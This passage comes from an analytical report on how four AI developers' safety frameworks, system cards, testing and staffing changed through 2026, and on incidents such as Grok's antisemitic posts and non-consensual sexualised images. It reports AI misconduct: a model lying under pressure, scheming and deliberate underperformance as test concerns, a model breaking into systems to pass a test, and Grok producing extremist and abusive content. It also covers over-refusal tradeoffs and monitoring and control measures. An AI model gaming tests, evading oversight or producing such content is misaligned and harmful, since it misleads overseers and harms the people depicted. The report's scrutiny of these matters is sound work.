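| Audits by the staff responsible for each risk | Periodic | Replaced by legal and compliance reviews |
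| Loss-of-control scenarios | "Speculative"; xAI measures deception and flattery | Kept |
| Emergency shutdown | xAI "may" shut a system down temporarily | Kept |
| Person who decides on release | None named | Still none named |

Some of these changes are improvements. The one-in-two limit was a poor criterion, and the sentence about benefits had made it easy to ignore. The new rule covers development as well as release and has no exception based on what competitors do. Taken literally, it is the broadest pause pledge any of the four companies now has.

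It is also the hardest to break, because xAI doesn't say what level of risk it would find unacceptable or who would decide. In August 2025, outsiders could compare the 71.9% result with the 50% target and see that the company had missed it. If the same model came out today, they would have no target to compare the result with. The Institute's panel called the earlier thresholds "effectively non-binding" because no procedure connected them to decisions about release. The June policy includes such a procedure but no longer sets thresholds.

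xAI also cut a sentence acknowledging that AI systems might develop values at odds with humanity's interests and do widespread harm. Within two months Musk was telling staff at Cursor that AI would inevitably become too advanced for humans to control.

### What Anthropic took out of its pledge

Anthropic had the plainest pause pledge of the four companies, so its retreat is the easiest to follow. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out capability levels and the safeguards each would need. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version to keep the pledge, described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of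 catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Starting with version 2.0 in October 2024, a footnote let Anthropic consider lowering the required safeguards if a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. The pledge did not otherwise depend on what rivals did.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that pledge with two lists. The first contains what the company plans to do regardless of what others do. The second, stricter list contains what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low, and Anthropic will not promise to follow it alone.

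Anthropic's reason for giving up its pledge is a collective action problem, in which each party acting sensibly by itself produces a bad result for all. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, argues that the danger to the public depends on every developer's models. If a careful company paused and the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced systems. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

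Some of the pledge survives in an appendix on competitors. It contains competitor clauses, terms that make a company's safeguards depend on what its rivals do. Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, which are those past its threshold for automating AI research:

1. Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks its lead is significant.
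2. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies in a close race with at least one careless company, because the closeness rules out the first and the careless company rules out the second. If xAI reached this level of capability with the safeguards it has today, Anthropic would be free to continue with weaker precautions than it recommends to everyone. It would also be free to continue if it were unsure what rivals were doing, because both promises require clear or strong evidence of that, and rivals keep most of it secret.

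In April 2026 Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, which it described as a clarification. This statement is still much weaker than the promise it replaced.

Anthropic gave the public more information in return. Every three to six months it now publishes a Risk Report, in which it assesses how dangerous its models are overall and whether the benefits justify the danger. About once a year, it pays for an outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any decision that relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous. These measures do improve transparency and accountability, as Anthropic (2026) said when it announced the rewrite. But outsiders, who could hold the company to a rule under the old policy, now mostly learn how it reached its decision.

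### OpenAI's competitor clause and its safety cases

OpenAI's competitor clause, part of its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, came ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. It allows the company to adjust its safeguards in light of the risks that other developers' models already pose. According to the Institute, OpenAI may do this only if the change does not increase the overall risk of severe harm, the company acknowledges it publicly, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's. The framework counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

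These conditions are stricter than they first appear, since OpenAI cannot use the clause quietly. But the last one compares OpenAI with whichever rival prompted the change. If that rival's model helped with nine in ten requests about nerve agents, OpenAI could truthfully call its own model more protective for helping with five in ten. Only the first condition would then constrain OpenAI, and OpenAI itself judges whether the overall risk has gone up.

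OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff from across the company, reviews test results and recommends safeguards, but executives can overrule it, and the Safety and Security Committee can overrule them. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, according to Not For Private Gain. There is no comparable public evidence that a body above the executives has held up a release at xAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

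On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet its framework's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The Institute lists stronger safeguards and a halt to development among the measures that the framework attaches to Critical models.

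By then OpenAI was already rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the revision followed signs that Astra was close to the threshold. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI said it had written most of the original in December 2023 and that the document was obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. That explanation is plausible, and the new rules won't necessarily be softer. But the company was changing its rules for the most dangerous models just as it first had to apply them.

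OpenAI has since described an approach that is more demanding in one important respect. It involves safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power rely on them. The usual test lets a model through if it finds no signs of danger, whereas a safety case requires the developer to show why the model is safe. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that the company should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it could not yet make them as rigorous as an airline's.

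OpenAI announced its use of safety cases on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. The first review addresses a weakness, because a model can do damage inside a company long before customers see it. The value of the reviews will depend on who can reject a safety case. If leadership can overrule the reviewers, as it can overrule the Safety Advisory Group, a model could still pass with a weak safety case.

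### Google DeepMind's missing decision-maker

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and its security requirements are more detailed than most companies'. They are based on a scale of protection against theft devised by the research organisation RAND. A model that could help substantially with weapons or cyberattacks needs roughly the second level on the scale. One that could greatly speed up AI research needs the third, and one that could automate it needs the fourth. The company also sets alerts a little below each threshold, so it has some warning before a model crosses.

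Google DeepMind's framework is much vaguer about stopping. Earlier versions contained pause commitments, and one of the Institute's reviewers judged that the company has since "effectively voided" them. In version 3.1, the company will release a model to the public only after the "appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. If the model has reached a critical level, that finding must include a safety case. For the dangers of automated research and misaligned models, the safeguards also apply to high-risk uses inside the company. The Institute records no equivalent rule for halting a model during training, which Google also agreed to in Seoul and which would be more expensive than withholding a release.

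The framework has also become less clear about who decides. Version 2.0 named the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council as examples of bodies that would approve a response when a model crossed a threshold. The Institute found no specific decision-maker in version 3.1, no executive in charge of risk, no board committee and no audit. The same councils may well still meet. But Hassabis says that superintelligence may prove hard to control, and his company's framework does not make clear whether he, Pichai or a committee would be responsible for refusing to proceed.

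### A threshold met: Anthropic in November 2026

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. This threshold is the closest to Amodei's warnings because it is meant to detect the start of recursive self-improvement.

A company can meet it in two ways. The first is to have models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is for AI capabilities to improve at double the usual rate, with two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, so one year at double the rate would have to bring about the same gain. Doubling the researchers' output would not be enough by itself, because twice the work doesn't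 necessarily produce twice the progress.

The second route also requires the new rate to be double both what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Automation, not just more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for much of the increase, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further. Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July. The July version made clear that steady or slowing progress does not count, even if only AI is keeping it from slowing more. The company said the threshold had proved difficult to put into practice, and the next few months confirmed this.

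In its August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, checked the relevant section with access to the unredacted report. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

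Anthropic changed its mind within about two weeks. On 26 October it warned investors in its prospectus that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. In its system card of 9 November, it judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. The next day it declared the threshold met, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress.

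The system card and the declaration are compatible because the policy counts a doubling the company expects as well as one it observes. Anthropic deserves some credit for using that provision, because the research behind a trend is months old by the time it shows up in test scores, and a company that waited for proof would act too late.

The policy then called for five things:

1. ambitious research projects on security, aimed at protecting models from the world's best-resourced attackers;
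2. an "eyes on everything" system, which records all critical AI development and uses AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or models;
3. systematic checks of what Claude tends to do, including by examining its internal workings;
4. a team or system inside the company that is better at getting past Claude's safeguards than all the outsiders it pays to try;
5. published Risk Reports on all of this, which at least one independent expert must review.

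None of the five is a pause. Until February, Anthropic's policy normally required adequate safeguards before the company trained or deployed a model capable of catastrophic harm. The stricter precautions are now among its recommendations to the industry. They include security good enough to stop top-tier states from stealing a model, and controls that even the company's chief executive could not bypass.

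Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished the fourth item on the list on 6 October, almost three months early, by building an automated system and comparing its results with the outsiders'. The comparison covered only safeguards against biological weapons, so it doesn't show that the company would find the weaknesses in its defences against cyberattacks.

Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and would report further. Zinner, writing two days later, found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The filing did not specify which future models Anthropic meant or how much acceleration it expected from them. Outsiders could not work this out either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted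 most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

It is less clear whether the declaration triggers the promises about competitors. They apply once Anthropic has a highly capable model or will "imminently" develop one, and the company has said that it expects to cross the threshold but not when. If such a model is imminent, Anthropic must delay until it can show that the risk is contained, unless a rival is close, in which case it may not have to. Anthropic delayed its next major training run at the end of November, but none of the five measures required it to.

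### Do competitor clauses reward carelessness?

The Institute's reviewers think these clauses make everyone less safe. One said the frameworks share a rule that "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices". The panel concluded that this encourages a collective race to the bottom. If three companies each plan to spend three months making a model safe and one skips the work, the second can invoke its competitor clause and cut its three months to one, and the third can then point to two careless rivals. The least careful company would set the standard for all three without any of them breaking a promise. Another reviewer blamed Anthropic in particular, whose policy other companies and lawmakers had used as a model, and judged that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

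This criticism doesn't apply to xAI, which has no competitor clause. But xAI is the sort of rival whose conduct allows the others to relax their own commitments.

Anthropic replies with its collective action argument that stopping alone would not prevent the race and would give the lead to less careful developers. A pledge that a company would drop under pressure may also be worse than none, because governments and the public might rely on it. On this view, Anthropic is only being honest about what it would have done anyway.

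The effect of one company stopping alone depends largely on whether its rivals would carry on. A halt could slow everyone down if it persuaded a government to act or gave staff at rival companies grounds to demand the same, but it could make things worse if rivals hired the idle researchers. No leading company has stopped for long enough to test this.

The reply is a better defence of continuing than of how the companies wrote their new rules. A company can refuse to stop alone and still publish a numerical threshold for what counts as too dangerous, name the person who decides, and say in advance what its rivals would have to do for it to stop. Anthropic has done some of this and xAI almost none. The text that all four signed in Seoul made no exception for careless rivals, but it did allow companies to change their approach if they explained the change publicly, as Anthropic has done at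 length.

Anthropic writes in its policy that the best way to apply its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties, rather than the companies themselves, to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. Competitor clauses would then have little purpose, since no company would need to guess how careful the others were being.

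## Testing, publication and safety staff before a release

A safety framework depends on tests, and outsiders can judge the tests only if the company publishes them. All four companies publish system cards for at least some of their models. xAI released Grok 4 without one in July 2025, which researchers at two rival companies publicly criticised. xAI has published at least six since. The recent cards contain far more than the early ones, but xAI writes them mainly to show what its models are good at. They contain very little about loss of control, a danger Musk often warns about.

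### What a system card should let an outsider check

A reader needs to know which dangerous abilities the company tested for and how hard the testers tried to bring them out. This effort, which researchers call elicitation, matters because a low score on a hacking test may mean that the model can't hack, or that it refused to take part.

Two of xAI's model cards show how refusals can hide a model's ability. Both report scores on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software flaws and build working attacks on them. In SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), published in July under the name the company then used, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 0.0% because it refused every task. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published a month later, used scores that rival developers had obtained with their safeguards switched off. Opus 4.8 scored 78.1%, less than two points below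 Grok 4.6. It already had this ability when it scored 0.0%, and anyone who found a way past its refusals could have used it.

Good testers use a "helpful-only" copy of the model, which its developer has not trained to refuse. They give it the tools a real attacker would have and let it try many times. If a model card omits these details, readers can't tell whether a poor result reflects the model's limited ability or inadequate testing.

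The card should then report how well the safeguards work when switched on. A filter that stops 99 in 100 harmful requests can still fail against repeated attempts. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who makes 200 attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. The card should also report how often the safeguards block legitimate work, because a company can get a perfect score on harmful requests by refusing everything.

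A company has an interest in good test results, so readers need to know who else tested the model, whether those outsiders had access before the release, whether the company paid them, and whether they were free to publish what they found.

### The release of Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published no system card. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, complained that there was no information about any safety tests. He wrote that the chatbot offered advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods, and that it was unclear whether xAI had done any safety training at all. He also objected to Grok's "companion mode", which he thought would deepen the emotional dependence that some people already develop on chatbots.

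Samuel Marks, the Anthropic researcher, called the lack of a report "reckless" (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). He asked which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results meant more safeguards were needed. He also pointed out that Grok 4 was already behaving in ways nobody had documented. For example, it looked up Musk's opinions before answering questions about Israel and the Palestinians.

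Barak and Marks both worked for competitors, and OpenAI had itself released a model without a card three months earlier. That is a reason to be careful with their judgements about xAI's motives. But their main complaint, that xAI had not published a card, was easy to check.

Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, disputed the claim that the company had done no testing. He said it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. xAI did not answer when Nolan asked whether it had a card or would publish one. Hendrycks's reply addresses only part of the criticism, because a company could truthfully say it had tested a model even if a weapons test gave an alarming result and it released the model anyway.

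xAI published its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) on 20 August, six weeks after releasing the model and on the same day as its finished risk policy. The company judged that Grok 4 presented a low risk of both malicious use and loss of control. It reported that the model knew much more about hacking than earlier models, but that outside testers had found it less able than a human professional to carry out an attack from start to finish. It also admitted that earlier Grok models had been willing to help with serious crimes. xAI had also released those models without publishing safety tests, so it had not warned their users of this.

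This still doesn't settle Barak's question about the model people were using in July. xAI described its safeguards "as of this writing", in August. They included a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions in every conversation, and xAI credited the prompt with reducing many of the behaviours it had tested for. But Nolan reported that xAI had changed Grok 4's prompts after the release in response to bad answers. The card therefore describes a model with different protections from the one xAI launched.

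xAI may not have broken a promise, despite the criticism. It had not joined the White House commitments. In Seoul it promised to report its models' capabilities and limitations, but that commitment sets no deadline, so a model card published six weeks late arguably satisfies it. The delay is harder to reconcile with Musk's warnings, because xAI was asking the public to take its most advanced model on trust.

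### Late and missing reports at Google and OpenAI

xAI was not the only company to fall short that year. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. It explained that it regarded the first release as experimental, and said that it had tested the model for safety. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April with no card. It said that it would not publish a separate one because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

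Google's explanation that the model was "experimental" is weak, because people could misuse it from the first day, however unfinished it was. Google had also promised the White House a report on each significant new model, and it was advertising this one as its most intelligent.

OpenAI had a better case for not publishing a card for GPT-4.1. If the model was less capable in dangerous fields than models OpenAI had already reported on, a new card would have told readers little. xAI made much the same argument a few months later, when its coding model failed the company's own honesty criterion. But the developer decides which models count as frontier models, and outsiders can't check that decision without the test results.

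xAI, Google and OpenAI each let people use a model without having published a report on it. xAI's delay was the longest for a flagship model, and unlike Google and OpenAI, it gave no reason.

### What xAI publishes now

In its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), dated 19 September, xAI reused the refusal test from the Grok 4 card and again found the risk low. It wrote that its safeguards could "curtail a majority of the risk", which could mean any share over half. xAI used the same test that November in its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). Repeating a test makes models easy to compare, but it also gives developers time to train their models, deliberately or not, to do well on that test.

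xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), published in April, was broader. It covered manipulation of people as well as weapons and cyberattacks, and xAI had given outside evaluators an early version of the model so that they could test its refusals. But customers could run Grok 4.20 either as one agent or as several working together, and xAI ran its tests on the single agent unless it noted otherwise. If a team of agents is better at a dangerous task than one agent, most of those tests would have missed it.

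The timing of xAI's model cards has been uneven. Grok 4.5 was already available on 9 July 2026, according to *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026), but its card is dated 14 July. The Grok 4.6 card is dated 12 August, the day the model was released (SpaceXAI, *Introducing Grok 4.6*, 2026). The news site Forkast complained that Grok 4.6 had no card either, but much of the site's output looks automated, and the date on the card is better evidence. On 17 August xAI corrected some of the card's results, including those for the safety tests on hacking, self-harm and honesty.

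Grok 4.7 followed on 21 September, and xAI made a few safety claims in the launch announcement. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) describes an "entirely new safeguard stack" and calls the model the strongest the company had tested at refusing harmful requests, but it does not link to a model card. Readers cannot simply rely on the card for Grok 4.6, because Grok 4.7 has a larger underlying model and went through a longer period of reinforcement learning.

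The Grok 4.6 card is the fullest account of xAI's testing. xAI says the card's primary purpose is to describe what the model can do and show where it is "most useful". About 21 pages cover coding, office work, engineering, AI research and search, and about 11 cover safety. Some of the safety results are good. On xAI's own hacking test, Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of the requests that could help an attacker, compared with 22.8% for Opus 4.8 and 35.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and it refused none of the harmless requests. xAI had an advantage because it designed the test, but it did at least publish its rivals' scores next to its own.

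The biology results are harder to interpret. On the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model has to find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure, Grok 4.6 scored 67.4%. Expert virologists averaged about 22% when researchers introduced the test in 2025. xAI nevertheless concluded that Grok 4.6 was below the safety thresholds in its framework and would give only limited help to someone who already had training. But the framework xAI adopted on 30 June contains no numerical threshold, so a reader can't tell how far below the model is or what score would have been too high. The conclusion also leaves out people without training, who are a much larger group.

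xAI presents the model's contribution to AI research as an achievement. It asked an early version of Grok 4.6 to make Grok's own chat service run faster. In five hours the model worked through 297 possible improvements and proposed seven changes to the code, three of which xAI now uses. They sped up the two stages of producing an answer by 1.5% and 3.1%. This is a modest gain, but it is also a small instance of recursive self-improvement. xAI measures the ability, writes approvingly that it will help produce more capable models and, unlike Anthropic, sets no level at which it would become a concern.

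The card has little on loss of control. xAI tested for flattery and used a revised version of MASK to test for lying under pressure. Grok 4.6 lied in 1.9% of cases. This figure isn't comparable with the 71.9% that xAI reported for its coding model a year earlier, because the new version doesn't count obvious role-play as lying. The change addresses a fair criticism of the original test, but it doesn't help detect scheming, in which a model hides its own aims from the people overseeing it. The card has no section on scheming or sabotage.

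xAI has a considered reply to those who want more caution. Doctors, researchers and disease-monitoring programmes use Grok, and a model that refuses routine biology makes it harder for them to detect an outbreak early. SpaceXAI rates this risk as "equally serious" as the risk of helping someone do harm. The reply has some force, since a badly designed filter can obstruct thousands of legitimate users for every criminal it stops. Still, a researcher whom Grok refuses can usually turn to a colleague or another tool, and nobody can undo the release of a dangerous virus. If the two risks are equal, it can only be because needless refusals are so much more common, and xAI has not published an estimate of either.

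LatchBio, a biology software company, tests whether models refuse disguised requests for dangerous work while still helping with routine research. Its results suggest that xAI has improved this balance. The version of Grok 4.6 that LatchBio tested most recently did better than any other model it had tried, and much better than earlier versions. This is a success for xAI, but it came after the launch, so the earliest users may have had weaker protection.

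### How the other companies' reports compare

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have introduced more capable models since the spring: GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Mythos 5.2 and Gemini 4. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 is dated 9 November. The Future of Life Institute last compared all four companies on the same questions in its July Index, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. The table's entries on outside testing for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are based on the Institute's findings and do not always refer to the model in the second column.

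| Company | Report | What it covers | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4.6 card, dated on release day in August 2026; no card linked from the announcement of Grok 4.7 | Hacking, biology and chemistry, AI research, attempts to get past safeguards, self-harm, honesty and flattery; no section on scheming or sabotage | Unnamed evaluators for hacking; Scale AI for radiological and nuclear requests; LatchBio for biology, after release |
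| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Instant card, May 2026 | Biology and chemistry, hacking, AI self-improvement, and the safeguards for dangerous abilities | Diverse testers, some of them paid; some testing ended only after many staff were using the model |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 card, April 2026 | AI research, hacking, safeguards, honesty, deliberate underperformance, awareness of being tested, the model's welfare | "Minimal external footprint", in one reviewer's words |
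| Google DeepMind | Card for the flagship model that the Institute graded | Tests linked to its safety framework, in somewhat less detail than OpenAI's or Anthropic's | Some paid testers; no formal audit |

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* (2026) has 231 pages, more than five times as many as xAI's card for Grok 4.6. Bad results can be hard to find in a document that long, but Anthropic uses some of the space for questions that xAI leaves out, such as whether the model recognises that it is being tested and whether it deliberately performs worse than it could. Both questions bear directly on Amodei's warning that testing might not reveal a dangerous fault.

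In *GPT-5.5 Instant*, OpenAI treated the model as having reached its "High" level for both cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and applied the matching safeguards. It was the first model in the faster Instant series to be treated this way. Readers can disagree with the choice of safeguards, but they can see that the test results led to a decision. In the Grok 4.6 card, xAI reports high virology scores and reassures the reader, but avoids drawing a similar conclusion.

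The Institute's panel gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for how well they assess risk, and gave xAI a D-. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's tests, including weak elicitation and the absence of any data on AI research. xAI has since included data on AI research in the cards for Grok 4.5 and 4.6. It has also begun to test for hacking with the safeguards off, and to give outside evaluators an unrestricted version of the model. The July grade is therefore somewhat out of date. However, xAI doesn't name the evaluators, and its only account of their work is one sentence saying that they confirmed its own results.

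### Uplift trials and independent review

Two of the panel's criticisms apply to all four companies. One is that none had carried out a human uplift trial on the flagship model the panel graded. An uplift trial measures whether a model helps people do something dangerous, which a quiz about viruses cannot measure. Suppose 60 volunteers with no laboratory training attempt a harmless task that resembles a step in making a weapon. Half can use only the internet, and the rest can also use the model. If three people in the first group succeed and twelve in the second, the model has raised the success rate from 10% to 40%.

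A trial like this could show how much a model helps a beginner, which Grok's virology score does not. A model might know more than the experts and still be of little use to a beginner who can't follow its instructions, or it might teach beginners well. Trials are slow and expensive, and the company may have replaced the model by the time the results arrive. That is a fair reason not to run one before every release. It is a weaker reason for running none on any of the four flagships, since a trial on one model would show how well its quiz scores indicate real danger.

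The panel also found that almost no company obtains an independent review of its safety tests. Outside testing is often not fully independent, because a company may choose the testers, pay them, decide which version of the model they see and limit what they can publish. The Institute noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer testers payment, and that other companies disclose little about how independent their testers are. A tester who depends on a company for the next contract has a reason to soften criticism. Readers need to know about payment, even though it does not make the results false and few skilled testers can afford to work for nothing.

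Anthropic has since done more than the panel credited it with. METR publicly reviewed one section of the company's August Risk Report and checked Anthropic's reasoning as well as its model.

The timing of outside testing is another weakness. OpenAI was the only company to disclose when this testing took place relative to its own staff's use of the model, and it admitted that some of the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". Finishing the tests before public release is early enough if the danger is a criminal customer, but not if it is loss of control, which could happen during internal use. OpenAI is the easiest company to criticise here because it disclosed the timing, and the Institute could not say whether the others did better.

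A harsher reviewer accused companies of "safety-washing", meaning that they present their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences on the largest risks are marginal. That is too harsh a description of the tests, because checking whether a model schemes is better than not checking. But none of the four companies can name an independent body that has examined all its tests and found them good enough.

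### Safety staff and computing power

Testing takes people and computers, and a company short of either will usually give priority to the next product. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It made the team an unusually specific promise of 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years.

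The promise was smaller than it sounded because the amount of computing power was fixed. If OpenAI's total increased tenfold, the team's share would fall to 2%. The arrangement lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members to other groups. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". The new arrangement included no public commitment to a specific amount of computing power for safety work. OpenAI could argue that safety researchers are more effective when they work alongside product teams, which is a reasonable way to organise a company.

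*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that several researchers responsible for safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly within about a week in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who had led safeguards research at Anthropic, warned in a public letter that the world was in peril from AI and other crises, and wrote that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern what people do. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Neither said that their company had released a particular model despite a failed test, so the resignations are stronger evidence of unhappiness among people close to the work than of a specific failure.

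Protest resignations by safety staff are also a poor way to compare companies, because a company with hardly any safety staff would have fewer of them. Anthropic and OpenAI employ many people who took their jobs because they were worried about AI, and such people are likely to voice their concerns publicly when they leave.

xAI may be doing little safety work. A former employee told The Verge in February 2026 that safety was dead at the company. The Institute found no evidence of a "meaningful safety team" there and advised xAI to build one. But xAI had declined for the first time to fill in the Institute's survey, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all completed. The Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company does little or discloses little.

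The Grok cards show that xAI does some safety work. The tests for Grok 4.6 include harmful requests in six languages, long conversations that gradually wear down a model's refusals, and checks that it directs people in crisis to help. This is competent work on misuse and user protection, but none of it is research on how to control a system more capable than its makers. The panel gave xAI an F for its preparation for that problem, Google DeepMind a D, and OpenAI and Anthropic a D+. The panel thought that even the other three had no explicit strategy, but ranked them above xAI for their research and their support of outside researchers.

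Safety staff are also more useful if they can object without losing their jobs. Anthropic and OpenAI have published their whistleblowing policies, and Google DeepMind has disclosed at least some of its arrangements, according to the Institute. However, the panel cited complaints of retaliation at Google DeepMind and the alleged firing of Ryan Beiermeister at OpenAI as signs that practice at those companies did not match policy. xAI has published no whistleblowing policy, and in June it deleted its safety framework's promise of protection from retaliation. Its engineers could still report safety concerns inside the company, but they would have no public promise of protection if they did.

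## Harm and loss-of-control incidents and how each company responded

All four companies have had serious incidents since 2024, and these involve two different kinds of failure. In the first, ordinary safeguards are too weak, and a chatbot goes along with a malicious or vulnerable user when it should refuse or direct them to help. In the second, a model does things nobody asked for, such as breaking into a company's computers to pass a test. The second kind is the closest so far to the loss of control that the leaders warn about.

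For each incident, this section covers whether the leader had warned of that kind of harm, whether the company could have foreseen it, how soon the company told the public, and what it changed. xAI's known failures all involved safeguards, and the company had plenty of warning about the largest. OpenAI had the most serious case of models exceeding their instructions. Anthropic examined its own cases most closely, and Google said nothing publicly about its case until a newspaper asked.

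### Grok's antisemitic posts

On 8 July 2025, Grok's account on X, Musk's social network, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and temporarily stopped the account from replying in text. Four days later, the company apologised and explained that a software change had given the account some outdated instructions for 16 hours. These told Grok not to worry about offending the politically correct and to match the tone of any post it answered, which led it to echo extremist views when replying to extremists. xAI removed the instructions and published the new ones.

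Musk had never warned of this specific harm, but the episode is somewhat relevant to his warnings. A few lines of text changed the character of a system whose posts millions of people could read, and xAI did not predict it. That is a poor sign for a company that may have to get a model's values right in advance.

xAI also had a recent precedent. In May 2025, Grok had begun bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, and promised stricter checks on such changes and a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. Within two months, another change to the instructions had got past whatever checks existed. xAI deserves credit for a quick and specific explanation, but it released Grok 4 the day after the posts, without a system card.

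### Sexualised images of real people

In late December 2025, X users found that Grok would edit photographs of real people to undress them or put them in sexual poses. Many used it on women who had posted ordinary pictures of themselves, and some used it on children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, roughly 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

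xAI's first significant restriction, on 9 January 2026, was to limit image-making on X to paying subscribers. That reduced the number of people who could do this but left the ability on sale. On 14 January X said that it had stopped Grok's account from editing real people into revealing clothing, for subscribers as well. The restriction was incomplete. When Reuters journalists tested Grok afterwards with photographs of themselves and colleagues, it produced sexualised images for 45 of their first 55 requests, even though they had often said that the person did not consent.

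People inside and outside the company had raised concerns beforehand. The Washington Post reported in February that safety staff at X had repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. CNN reported that Musk had complained of "over-censoring" and that three members of xAI's small safety team had left in the weeks before the scandal. Outside groups had warned of the danger in August 2025, when xAI introduced a "spicy" setting in its image and video generator.

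Musk's defence was that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. He also said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, and that when users found a way around the rules, xAI fixed the fault immediately. But most of these users typed a plain request, with no workaround, and Grok carried it out. Users are responsible for what they request, but the fault here lay in what xAI had decided to allow.

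Regulators responded faster than xAI did. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom, California's attorney general and the European Commission all opened investigations in January. xAI's safety framework at the time covered weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but not sexual abuse through images, so xAI could have released the feature while fully complying with the framework.

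The harm is also far from the extinction that Musk talks about, so the incident does not show that he is insincere about that risk. But xAI took about two weeks to impose a partial halt when its product was doing obvious damage and a complete halt was available. In its framework, xAI says only that it "may" temporarily shut down a dangerous system.

### Chatbot deaths and deliberate misuse at the other companies

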